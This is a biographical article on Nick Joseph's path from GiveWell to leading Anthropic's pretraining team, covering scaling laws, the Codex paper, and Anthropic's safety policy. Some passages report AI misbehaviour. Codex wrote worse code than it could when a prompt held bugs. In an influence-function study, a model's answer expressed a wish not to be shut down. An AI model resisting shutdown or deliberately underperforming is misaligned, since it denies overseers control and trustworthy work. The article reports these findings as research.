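# Nick Joseph: career from OpenAI to head of pretraining at Anthropic

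## From global poverty to AI safety, 2016 to 2020

Nick Joseph leads pretraining at Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude language models. Pretraining is the stage when a model learns from very large amounts of text. It has historically used most of the computing power that goes into a model, so the capability of each new Claude depends a good deal on his team.

As a student, Joseph meant to become an economist and work on global poverty, but he turned to AI after a long run of arguments that he felt he kept losing. His fullest public account of that period is an interview he gave Rob Wiblin on 30 May 2024 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity. He was recalling events from four to eight years earlier, and 80,000 Hours had played a part in them.

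### Pretraining, loss and scaling laws

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that could come next. It calculates these probabilities using adjustable numbers called parameters, of which large models have hundreds of billions. Before training, the parameters are random and the predictions are useless. In pretraining, a computer runs the model over a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, compares each prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable. Nobody has to label the examples, because the next word in the text is the correct answer.

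The loss measures how wrong the predictions are, so lower is better. For language models it is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct word, averaged over the text. If the model gave the correct word a probability of one half, the loss for that word is 0.69. If it gave the word a probability of one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6.

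After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or do what a user asks. Later training, called fine-tuning, turns it into an assistant. In one common method, a form of reinforcement learning, people rate the model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Joseph told Wiblin that his team at Anthropic hands the pretrained model to separate fine-tuning teams. He estimated that pretraining had historically used perhaps 99% of the computation in many cases.

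More compute can go into a bigger model (more parameters) or into more training text, and in practice developers increase both. What they get in return follows a regular pattern, which researchers call a scaling law. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, in *Scaling laws for neural language models* (2020), a study from the AI company OpenAI, measured the loss of many language models and found that it falls as a power law in model size, in the amount of data and in compute. With L for the loss and C for the compute, a power law has the form

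L = a · C^(−b)

where a and b are constants fitted to the measurements. If b were 0.05, to take a round figure, ten times the compute would multiply the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, and the next tenfold increase would multiply it by 0.89 again. On such a curve the gains keep coming, but every further step of the same proportion costs ten times as much as the one before. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, a range of over ten million to one. The depth and width of the network made little difference.

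A company can therefore fit the curve on small, cheap models and estimate the loss of a large one before paying to train it. Joseph credits that predictability with giving OpenAI the confidence to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model, which was expensive by the standards of the time. He also gave two reasons why capable people kept expecting the trend to break. It is unintuitive that a program already trained on a large part of the internet mainly needs to train on more text. Scaling is also hard to do correctly, and a mistake in the set-up can make extra compute look useless, which outsiders can't easily distinguish from a real limit.

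Forecasting a model's loss is still not the same as forecasting what it will be able to do, because skill at a particular task can improve abruptly while the average error falls smoothly, as Wiblin pointed out in the same conversation. Anthropic is still studying the question. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, an investor's write-up of a 2026 conference session, describes a "Science of Scaling" team at Anthropic, led by Ted Moskovitz, that tries to reduce uncertainty before the company commits the compute.

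### GiveWell and the argument about AI

Joseph received a bachelor's degree in computer science from Harvard in 2017. The details of his degree and the dates of his early jobs come from *Nicholas Joseph*, a profile on The Org, an online directory of company org charts. The profile is not a strong source, but it lists the same employers in the same order as Joseph's own account, and its dates for his time at OpenAI, May 2020 to January 2021, fit the eight months he remembers.

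In the summer of 2016, before his final year, he worked as a research analyst at GiveWell, a nonprofit that evaluates charities to find where donations do the most good. He studied global health and economic programmes, and planned to do a PhD in economics and then pursue a career working on poverty.

A few people at GiveWell told him he should worry about AI safety. As he recounted to 80,000 Hours, they argued that people would at some point build superintelligent AI, meaning AI well beyond human ability, and that this could be a big risk. He left the internship thinking they were "crazy", and his family was also baffled when he told them. The advice is less odd than it sounds because GiveWell has close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members compare causes by how much good a given effort does, and many of them had come to rank risks from advanced AI alongside global health.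 GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky later went to work at Anthropic, where, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he helps design the policy that ties the company's precautions to what its models can do.

Joseph kept talking to people who held the view. He would argue that there was no need to worry, feel that he had lost the argument, and still not quite believe the conclusion. Eventually he found the case convincing enough to work in AI. He did not tell Wiblin which argument persuaded him, but the case he made to listeners in 2024 gives some idea. He said that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever a capable person can) would probably be the biggest technological change ever, and that it could go very well or very badly. He put the number of people working to make it go well in the thousands, perhaps the tens of thousands, which he thought was small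 for a problem of that size.

At the same time, the route through an economics PhD had turned out to be longer, harder and less likely to succeed than he had expected. He mentions this almost in passing, but it probably mattered, because he was weighing the arguments about AI against a plan that had already lost some of its appeal.

Joseph said the debates went on for "a few years", but The Org lists his first AI job as starting in December 2017, about sixteen months after his summer at GiveWell. Perhaps the debates felt longer than they were, or he is including debates he had after moving into the field.

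### Vicarious

That first job was at Vicarious, which Joseph described as an AGI lab that had shifted towards robotics products. He worked there as a research engineer until May 2020, training neural networks for computer vision and learning to do machine learning research.

One of his tasks was to locate an object so that a robot could pick it up and drop it in a box. He spent years on it and told 80,000 Hours that "it was really hard." When he later worked on code models at OpenAI, which are language models trained to write computer programs, he was startled that, by contrast, training a model on code with enough compute was sufficient for it to write code.

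He attributed the difference to neglect. Hardly anyone was working on code models, so the easy improvements had not yet been made. By 2024, he said, people had made many of them and new ones were much harder to find, although far more researchers and compute were going into the search. Neglect is probably not the whole explanation. Programmers had already put a huge amount of code on the internet, and a model that predicts the next word can learn from all of it. There is no comparable supply of pictures of cluttered bins with every object's exact position marked, so someone has to make that data by hand or by simulation. A robot also has to get the position right or it drops the object, whereas a program with a small mistake is often still useful. Joseph had spent more than two years on a problem where progress was slow before he worked on one where increasing scale brought improvements,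 and he has used the comparison to explain how easy progress on language models felt at first.

### 80,000 Hours and two rejections

Joseph's work at Vicarious was in AI but not on safety, and for a while he was content with that because he was learning. Then 80,000 Hours contacted him again. He had met people from the charity around the time of his GiveWell internship, at a short coaching session at the effective altruism conference EA Global, and some of them had been among those urging him towards AI. This time the charity was, in his words, "more pushy" and told him he should work directly on safety. It argued that AI was improving and that he should have an effect on safety research soon rather than spend longer preparing.

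Wiblin, who works at the charity, said he had not realised it had influenced Joseph so much and did not know whether it had helped, but Joseph credited it with connections and information as well as the push. As a guest on the charity's own podcast, Joseph had some reason to be generous, but his account is specific about what happened at each stage, and he criticised the charity's advice in the same conversation. He thought it steered too many people towards PhDs and research careers, and too few towards becoming very good software engineers, when most of the work in the field was engineering.

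By 2024 Joseph had changed his mind about timing, and his view was now close to what the charity had told him when he was at Vicarious. Asked that year whether people should take jobs at AI companies mainly to build skills for later, he was sceptical. He thought the field was so young and growing so fast that a newcomer could contribute quickly, and that anyone who expected AGI within five years would use up much of the remaining time by spending two years on preparation.

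Joseph thought OpenAI was producing by far the best safety research at the time, so he applied to work on safety there twice, and was rejected both times. Meanwhile, Vicarious, the robotics company where he worked, let him spend half of his working time reading safety papers. He also tried to do his own safety research, but found it difficult because he did not know where to begin.

### The Alignment Newsletter

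To keep himself motivated, he began writing for the Alignment Newsletter, which Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, had started in 2018. EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* describes weekly issues that summarised new research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and gave the summariser's opinion. By September 2019 the newsletter had grown beyond its first few volunteers. *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), a notice from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Shah worked, reports eight active summarisers, who could be paid if they wished, and a formal application process for new ones.

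The newsletter identified contributors only by first name. Several summaries are credited to "Nicholas" and are very probably Joseph's, since that is his full first name and he remembers writing for Shah in this period.

In hindsight, the most interesting of them is about scaling laws. OpenAI posted the paper by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues on 23 January 2020. Shah sent out issue 87 of the Alignment Newsletter, with Joseph's summary at the top, the next month; the forum archive GreaterWrong dates it 19 February. Joseph was still at Vicarious. Several people who did the early work on scaling laws would soon co-found Anthropic.

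He picked out three results. Loss depends strongly on scale and only weakly on the shape of the network. The power laws showed no sign of flattening at the best performance the researchers had reached. Larger models make better use of both data and compute, so the most efficient way to use a fixed amount of compute is to train a large model and stop before it has finished improving, though the natural instinct is to choose a model small enough to train to completion.

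Joseph wrote that the consistency of the power law made him "very optimistic about improvements in language modelling", which he thought could continue just by adding data, compute and parameters. But he was wary of drawing any conclusion about AGI, or even about other narrow fields of AI. He wanted to know whether the same pattern would appear in audio, reinforcement learning and vision, the field he worked in. Shah's next summary in the same issue gave part of an answer. It covered an earlier paper by Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues, who had found smooth power laws for data and model size in image classification as well as in language, though they had not varied compute.

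Joseph's caution about AGI did not last. He told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that by 2021 he had thought of large language models as the main path to AGI. The February 2020 summary is a useful check on his later recollections because he wrote it before GPT-3 came out and before he had any stake in OpenAI or Anthropic. It shows that he already expected scaling to keep improving language models but was not yet persuaded that this would lead to general intelligence.

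Another summary under the same name, from mid-2020, returns to his first subject with *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, David Roodman's study of world economic output since 10,000 BCE. Under exponential growth, output doubles at regular intervals, but Roodman found that over the long run the doublings have come faster and faster. A curve of that kind reaches infinity at a finite date (if each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into twice the length of the first). Taken literally, his fit put the date near 2047. The result surprised Nicholas, and he was unsure what to conclude from it, because a plain exponential fits the last 70 years quite well and it was unclear which trend should guide a forecast. He was more persuaded by the theory behind the model, which is that growth accelerates when people reinvest part of what they produce in better technology, and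 he asked for data on how large that part had been.

OpenAI offered Joseph a place on its safety team on his third application, and he left Vicarious in May 2020. He did not say why OpenAI changed its mind. In 2024 he advised people who wanted a job at an AI company to pick a role, start doing it in public, and then apply with the result. His newsletter work was a modest version of that, though he never claimed it got him hired.

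## OpenAI and the move to Anthropic, 2020 to 2021

Joseph spent most of his roughly eight months on OpenAI's safety team studying code models and how quickly they were likely to improve. The Org describes his work there as studying and forecasting AI systems, which fits what he told 80,000 Hours.

The safety team that trained models to write programs had worked on scaling from early on. In *Building Anthropic*, a video conversation that Anthropic released in December 2024, the company's founders recalled that the scaling work had been part of a safety team started by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. They thought that if they could forecast AI trends, people would take them, and safety, more seriously. They also wanted to train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, but the early models were not capable enough for that to work, so they had to make the models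 bigger first.

Joseph's own reason for studying code models was recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a better one. He gave the argument only briefly, but a fuller version is roughly that much of AI research is programming, so a model that writes code can do part of the research. The better it gets, the more it speeds up work on its successor. Anyone planning safety research therefore needs to know how fast code models are improving, because that affects how much time is left and which problems will come up first. Joseph said he had found the first language models trained on code "pretty scary" for this reason.

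He was less sure where the process would end. Elsewhere in the same interview, he imagined an AI that matched people at everything, with enough copies running to amount to a company of millions of AI researchers. But he added that problems get harder as a field advances, and he did not know whether progress would then be faster or slower than before.

### The Codex paper

OpenAI published the results of this work in July 2021, six months after Joseph left. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced Codex, a family of GPT models further trained on computer programs. Joseph is the ninth of 58 authors. The paper lists him under Anthropic, with a note that he did the work while at OpenAI. The same note applies to Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and Sam McCandlish. The author list does not show what Joseph contributed.

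GPT-3 could already write very simple programs from a short description, although nobody had trained it specifically to do so. To find out how much better a specialised model would be, the researchers collected Python code in May 2020, the month Joseph arrived. The code came from 54 million public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. The researchers filtered it down to 159 gigabytes and used it to train models of up to 12 billion parameters.

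They also needed a way to measure the result. Earlier tests often gave a model's program credit for resembling the text of a reference solution, but two programs can look different and do the same thing, or look almost identical when one of them is wrong. The researchers wrote 164 new problems by hand because the training data already contained answers to many published ones. Each problem gives the name and inputs of a function (a small, self-contained piece of a program) and describes what it should do. One asks for the sum of all the odd numbers in even positions in a list. The model writes the function, and a computer runs it in an isolated environment on test inputs, an average of about eight per problem. The answer counts as correct only if it passes every test.

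A model can also have several attempts at a problem. The researchers generated n = 200 answers to each one, counted the number c that were correct, and calculated the probability that at least one of k answers picked at random would be correct:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, so the fraction is the probability that every answer picked is wrong. The score is the average over all the problems. If only one of the 200 answers to a problem is correct, the model's chance of solving it is 0.5% with one attempt and 50% with a hundred, so a model that is only occasionally right can score much higher on the second measure.

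With one attempt, the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems and GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts, Codex solved 72.3% according to the paper's results table, though the abstract says 70.2%. GPT models of up to about 2.7 billion parameters stayed close to zero even with 100 attempts, while a Codex model with 2.5 billion parameters reached 59.5%. Codex-S, a version with extra training on correctly written standalone functions, solved 37.7% with one attempt and 77.5% with 100. In real work, users usually have no tests to identify a correct answer among 100 attempts. When the researchers instead chose the answer to which Codex-S gave the highest average probability, it was correct for 44.5% of the problems.

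Joseph recalled that after his years in robot vision, code models seemed "shockingly easy" to improve, and the results mostly support this. Starting from a model already trained on English did not improve the finished Codex, though it sped up training. GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model from outside OpenAI, was trained on text that was about 8% GitHub code, and it solved 11.4% of the problems with one attempt. Most of the gain seems to have come from training on a lot of code.

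The trend across model sizes matters more than the top score for the question Joseph was working on. In his newsletter summary that February, he had wondered whether scaling laws would hold outside ordinary language, and they did for code. The loss on code that the models had not seen fell as a power law in the number of parameters, with an exponent of −0.13, so a model ten times larger had a loss about 26% lower. The share of problems solved at the first attempt rose from 2.0% for a model with 12 million parameters to 13.2% at 300 million and 28.8% at 12 billion.

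Codex was still weak at programming. The researchers expected a strong student finishing an introductory course to solve more of the problems than Codex, despite having seen a tiny fraction of the code. They also tested it on artificial tasks that chained simple instructions, such as converting a text to lower case and then removing every third character. Each added instruction cut the success rate by a factor of two or three, whereas a person who can follow two such steps can generally follow ten.

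The finding most relevant to a safety team was that Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of when the prompt contained subtle bugs, even if the prompt also told it to write correct code. The gap was wider in larger models. This was probably because the model had learned to continue a file in the style in which it began, and buggy code in its training data tended to appear with more buggy code. Chen and colleagues called this misalignment because the model could have written better code but did not, and they expected the problem to persist or get worse with scale.

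A separate production version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers as they type. Joseph had studied code models to anticipate future developments, but work of this kind probably also sped them up.

These scores are now out of date. Claude programs well enough that a new group on Anthropic's pretraining team will use it to speed up pretraining research, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus that Anthropic filed for its share offering in October 2026 to mean that recursive self-improvement is the company's core business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. If he is right, Anthropic's business now depends on the development that worried Joseph in 2020.

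### Leaving OpenAI

By Joseph's account, all the leads of OpenAI's safety team left about eight months after he arrived, most of them to start Anthropic. Safety had been his main reason for being at OpenAI, and he "felt very aligned with their values and mission," so he went too. He did not criticize OpenAI in his account.

The founders have not said much more about what was wrong at OpenAI. In the 2024 video they described starting a company as a duty that none of them had wanted. By 2020 they had seen the results of GPT-3 and the scaling laws, and they felt they had to act soon and together to have any influence on what followed. One of them said they could not continue their work at OpenAI.

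Another founder had been reluctant to leave OpenAI. They had joined because it was a nonprofit with room for safety work, and although it suited them less over time, they doubted that another AI lab would make the world better off. After the group left, this founder argued for a long time for setting up a nonprofit that did only safety research. The group decided against this for practical reasons, and other founders mentioned how much capital AI had come to need. The founders gave these accounts four years later in a video made by their own company, so they had little reason to revisit old disputes.

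Sources differ by a month on when Anthropic was founded. Wiblin gave December 2020 when he introduced Joseph. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports a footnote in Anthropic's prospectus that gives January 2021. Both could be right if people began leaving OpenAI in December and the company started operating in January. The Org lists Joseph as starting at Anthropic in January 2021. On either date, he joined within weeks of the founding, before the company had any code.

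### The title of co-founder

Some descriptions of Joseph call him a founder. 80,000 Hours called him "one of the original cofounders of Anthropic" in the introduction to its 2024 episode. Wiblin evidently recorded that introduction after the interview, since he sums up his conclusions from it, so Joseph could not correct him on air. In the interview itself, Wiblin said only that Joseph was one of a fairly small group who left OpenAI alongside Dario and Daniela Amodei.

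Joseph did not use the title in his account of his career. He said that others left to start Anthropic and that he "also went to join". Earlier in the interview he credited much of the first work on scaling laws to "a bunch of the Anthropic founders", which suggests he did not count himself among them. Quartz, a business news site, called him "an early Anthropic hire" in May 2026. Capital Brief's *OpenAI founding member Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, citing the company, described him as head of pretraining.

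Anthropic counts seven co-founders. Seven people took part in the 2024 video, and the cover of the company's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), names Dario and Daniela Amodei "together with our five other co-founders". Joseph is not among the other five, whom Dina lists as Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah.

The term "co-founder" also has legal weight in the prospectus. The seven co-founders are to be the only initial members of a company that holds a single special share. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, but no vote on the directors whom an independent trust appoints. Other employees receive a different class of stock that lets them vote only on limited matters. The seven also own almost exactly equal stakes of about 240 million shares each, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s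 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*.

Anthropic has used the word "co-founder" more loosely elsewhere. Ben Mann, who also came from OpenAI and now co-leads the company's experimental products team, is not one of the seven and does not appear on the leadership page that Anthropic added to its website in August 2026. But the company called him a co-founder in an announcement on 14 October, twelve days before it filed the prospectus. Anthropic noted in a footnote to the filing that people often refer to Mann as a co-founder, and a spokesperson said it was still fair to call him one.

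Mann's case shows that someone missing from the list of seven may still fairly be called a co-founder. But Anthropic has publicly given Mann that title, and the footnote explains his position, not Joseph's. The only evidence for calling Joseph a co-founder is one line in a podcast introduction. Joseph left OpenAI in the same wave as the founders and joined Anthropic in January 2021, which the company gives as its founding month, but he is not one of the seven people it formally recognises as co-founders.

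## Building and leading Anthropic's pretraining team, 2021 to 2026

Anthropic had no code when Joseph arrived, and he started by helping to write the software that trains its models. He told 80,000 Hours that his early work was on spreading one training run across many chips and making it run faster. He and Tom Brown, the co-founder who had led the engineering of GPT-3, did much of this in long sessions, working together on the same code. By December 2021 the company was publishing experiments on models with up to 52 billion parameters.

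### Making one run use many chips

A model of that size does not fit on one chip. Training software typically stores each parameter's value, its latest adjustment and some running averages, which together take about 16 bytes per parameter. For 52 billion parameters that comes to roughly 830 gigabytes, while the best chips of 2021 had 80 gigabytes.

Engineers have several ways of dividing the work among chips, and they usually combine them. They can put copies of the model on different groups of chips, have each copy read different text, and average the adjustments. They can place successive layers of the network on different chips, each passing its results to the next. They can also split a single large multiplication across chips. All of these methods require the chips to send each other data, and chips sit idle while they wait for it.

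Engineers therefore track what share of the chips' maximum speed is used for the arithmetic of training. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company runs 10,000 chips for 30 days and each chip can do 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, they would do about 2.6 × 10^25 operations.

- At 30% useful work, the run gets 7.8 × 10^24 operations.
- At 45% useful work, it gets 1.2 × 10^25, or 1.5 times as much.

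The faster software could also finish the slower run's 30 days of work in 20. With the round scaling-law exponent of 0.05 used earlier, 1.5 times the compute lowers the loss by about 2%. The gain is small, but the company gets it on every run without buying more chips.

Joseph described this work in more detail in *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws*, a video interview that the start-up investor Y Combinator released on 30 September 2025. His team wrote its own software for distributed training instead of relying on existing packages. It worked out how its cloud provider had laid out the data centre, since connection speed depends on where the chips are. It also built its own profiler, a tool that records what each chip is doing at each moment, for runs that used many machines.

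He thought this efficiency helped a small company compete with much larger ones. Outsiders put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million, which a well-funded company could afford. Some established labs had the money and talent to move sooner. He said they hadn't because their researchers were used to independent projects, whereas a large language model needs many people to work on one shared system, and because many of them doubted that scaling would continue to work. This is plausible, but Anthropic also had a more direct advantage, since several of its first employees had already built GPT-3 and knew that the method worked.

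### From five people to more than forty

The pretraining team had five people when Joseph became its manager and over 40 by May 2024. That is about as many as Ivan Vendrov, a former employee, remembers in Anthropic's whole San Francisco office when he started in late 2022 (*Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, 2026).

Wiblin introduced him in 2024 as head of training, and Joseph narrowed this to pretraining. Most of the team's research consists of trying out ideas for the next model. Someone codes an idea, tests it on a small, cheap model, and moves to more expensive tests if it works. This might take anywhere from a day to months, depending on how complicated the idea is. Adding people helps only up to a point, because researchers often need to understand one result before designing the next experiment. Joseph said progress came in bursts, with months when everything worked and months when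 nothing did, but he saw no long-run trend in either direction.

People in AI usually name data, compute and algorithms as the three limits on progress. Joseph told 80,000 Hours that he thought of the limit on algorithms as a limit on people, since people come up with them, and he added time as a fourth. A company can have enough chips for a training run and still have to wait months for it to finish. Anthropic had a good deal of data and compute at the time, and he thought people and time were holding it back most.

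His emphasis had changed by September 2025. He told Y Combinator that outsiders underestimated how short of chips AI research was, and he described the Claude 4 models as Anthropic's first attempt at models of that kind. The two answers are compatible, because a larger team has more ideas to test and each test uses chips, so hiring to fix a shortage of people can create a shortage of compute. More chips would also let runs finish sooner, so the team could try again sooner.

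Joseph has said consistently that he needs engineers more than researchers. The mathematics of pretraining is fairly simple, and a competent student can write a small version of it. The hard part is making it run correctly and quickly on thousands of chips. He finds it hardest to hire people who can work at every level of the system, from how a model learns to how bytes move between machines. His preference for engineers fits his own career, since he came from applied robotics without a PhD, and he may be inclined to value the skills he has. At the start, everyone on his team could understand the whole system, but as the team grew he also needed specialists who spent all their time on one part, such as the attention mechanism (which lets a model relate each word to earlier ones) or the way the work is divided among chips. Specialists improve their own part more, but he worried that a team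 of them would take fewer big risks and that nobody would see how the parts fit together.

### What to train on, and what can go wrong

Models can be pretrained on tasks other than next-word prediction. Google's BERT, released in 2018, learned by filling in hidden words using the words on both sides. Joseph said next-word prediction won mainly because it worked better in practice. It also has a commercial advantage, because a model that repeatedly predicts the next word can write text, which a company can turn into a product. Sales then pay for more compute to train a better model. Joseph expected further progress to come more from scale and careful work on the basics than from a new training objective.

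Joseph said scaling laws had by then held over more than eleven orders of magnitude of compute, compared with the about seven that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues reported for some trends in 2020. In 2024 Wiblin had suggested to him that the trend might still break, because a model can approach human ability by copying what people have written but has nothing to copy once it has to write better than anyone ever has. Joseph agreed that more pretraining data alone would not make models superhuman at some tasks, but he thought it would make them superhuman in breadth. He thought this had already happened, since people have to specialise and Claude can answer questions on almost anything.

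He was less worried than many commentators about running out of text, and told Y Combinator's interviewer that he did not trust confident claims that AI companies had used up the internet. Nobody knows how much useful text the internet holds, partly because computers generate endless worthless pages, and developers can trade quality against quantity. But he accepted that data was growing more slowly than compute.

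Joseph worried more about bugs. A bug in an ordinary program usually makes it crash or give a visibly wrong answer. A bug in a training run may only make the model learn a little less well than it should, and nobody knows exactly how well it should have done. The fault might be in any of many thousands of lines of code, or in a chip that has begun to calculate wrongly. Joseph said a single such bug could set a team back by months, and because a large model takes months to train, a company could lose most of a model generation to it. As he had said in 2024, such a bug can be mistaken for a limit on scaling. A fitted scaling law helps to catch it, because a run whose loss is worse than the forecast probably has something wrong with it.

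Partly because pretraining is slow, Joseph thought researchers should generally do alignment work in fine-tuning when they could. They can repeat a fine-tuning experiment within hours or days, while a change to pretraining takes far longer to test and is harder to undo. He allowed for exceptions, because values that a model learns early might be more robust than values added at the end. This practical argument about the speed of experiments does not settle whether fine-tuning is enough for models much more capable than those of 2025.

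### Three papers

Joseph has also co-authored Anthropic research papers, three of which relate to these questions. Each has more than a dozen authors, so his share of the work is unclear. He may have mainly trained the models that his co-authors studied.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues compared ways of making a language model helpful, honest and harmless. They trained some models to imitate good answers and others to rank better answers above worse ones. Ranking worked much better on many tasks, and its advantage often grew with model size. They also tried an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, an early example of alignment work that doesn't fit neatly into either. In it, the model learned from rankings that people had already made on public websites, which reduced the number of new human ratings it needed.

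Danny Hernandez and colleagues studied the effect of duplicates in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022). They repeated 0.1% of the training data 100 times, so that it made up 10% of the text the model was trained on, and kept the other 90% unique. A model with 800 million parameters then did only as well as a model half that size, probably because it used much of its capacity to memorise the repeated text. The repetition especially damaged the parts of the network that copy patterns from earlier in a passage, which models use to pick up a new task from examples. A small amount of text that gets through a pretraining team's filters many times can therefore do as much harm as halving the model's size.

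In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Roger Grosse and colleagues estimated which training passages most influenced a model's answer. Measuring this directly, by adding a passage to the training data and training the model again, would take far too much compute. They used an approximation that avoids retraining, and made it work on models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test, the model's answer expressed a wish not to be shut down. The most influential passages for a small model mostly shared a few words with the answer, while those for the largest model shared its themes, such as survival and AI with humanlike emotions. Larger models therefore seem to generalise more abstractly, but a passage's estimated influence fell almost to zero when the researchers reversed the order of its key phrases.

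### Karpathy and research by Claude

In May 2026 Andrej Karpathy joined Joseph's team, reporting to him. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI, later led AI at Tesla, and is widely known for his free courses on neural networks. His job was to start a group within the team for research with Claude.

The hire follows from the bottlenecks that Joseph named two years earlier. If people and time limit progress, a model that can implement an idea, run experiments that need little compute and report the results relieves both. It does not relieve a shortage of chips and may worsen it, since there would be more ideas to test on the same machines. The hire also brings Joseph back to recursive self-improvement, which was his reason for studying code models at OpenAI. He now manages people who are trying to bring it about.

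### The loss curve and the 99% remark

Companies rarely publish the losses of their best models, but OpenAI and Anthropic both did at the end of 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published first, in November, and proposed that AI companies agree on limits, based partly on pretraining loss, that they would not cross until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December, four days after the company announced a delay to its next pretraining run.

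The loss curve is the closest thing to a public record of what Joseph's team has achieved. It runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, on the company's internal index of overall capability.

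Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection to using it as a limit was that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. He supported this with figures for OpenAI's models. The scores below come from 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article. The losses come from 极客慢生活's blog post *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026).

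| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had better pretraining but gained only 10 points over GPT-4o, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3. Anthropic's models followed the same pattern for a time. 极客慢生活 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

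Kaplan also objected that a company could easily change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. He added that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, and 凤凰网科技 reports evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan wanted companies to track several other things alongside loss, including a model's capability after all its training and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

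Joseph's best-known estimate, from May 2024, is that pretraining took "maybe 99%" of the compute in many cases. He was describing models built before OpenAI released o1 that September. His estimate is consistent with the results in the table, because a stage that uses little compute can still add a great deal of capability. But once reinforcement learning was producing gains of this size, companies had a clear reason to put more compute into it, so 99% is probably a poor guide to the models of 2026. By September 2025, Joseph himself treated the right split between the two stages as an open question that only experiments could answer.

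Anthropic has not published the current split, but it has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in total. That limit is roughly 300 times the operations used for GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23. A LessWrong user, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, cites a clarification by Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, that the total includes reinforcement learning. Another commenter there noted that the largest models could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

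Pretraining seems to have become more important in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, a group that tests AI models, and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. OpenAI measured this on its own code, so its loss levels cannot be compared with Anthropic's, but Anthropic's November model also had a sharp drop.

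Joseph complained in 2024 that after every increase in scale, people predicted that the next one would not help. Anyone who thought in 2025 that pretraining was finished, because reinforcement learning was getting most of the attention, made a similar mistake. More compute explains only part of the progress since then. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capability, though compute remains perhaps the most important resource for the research that finds them. Joseph sees algorithms as coming from people, the bottleneck he put first, so in his terms people have produced much of the progress since 2024.

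## His public case for Anthropic's safety policy, and what followed, 2024 to 2026

More than half of Joseph's May 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours is about Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (RSP), under which the company's precautions depend on the dangerous abilities its models show in tests. He began by saying that the policy was "not my direct role". Colleagues had designed it, and he was one of the people who had to train models under it.

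### How the policy worked in 2024

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 3, then Anthropic's newest model, was at ASL-2, the level for models that pose no real risk of catastrophe. ASL-2 required ordinary good practice, such as protecting the model's parameters from opportunistic thieves. At ASL-3, Anthropic would have to protect them from any attacker short of a government. It also could not release the model until experts had tried hard to misuse it and failed.

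Joseph used the term "red lines" for abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping an untrained person make a weapon of mass destruction as easily as an expert could. Anthropic was not supposed to train a model with such an ability until it had the next level's precautions in place. A model that passed a test for a red line would already be dangerous, so Anthropic instead used easier tests, called "yellow lines", which a model should pass well before it reached a red line.

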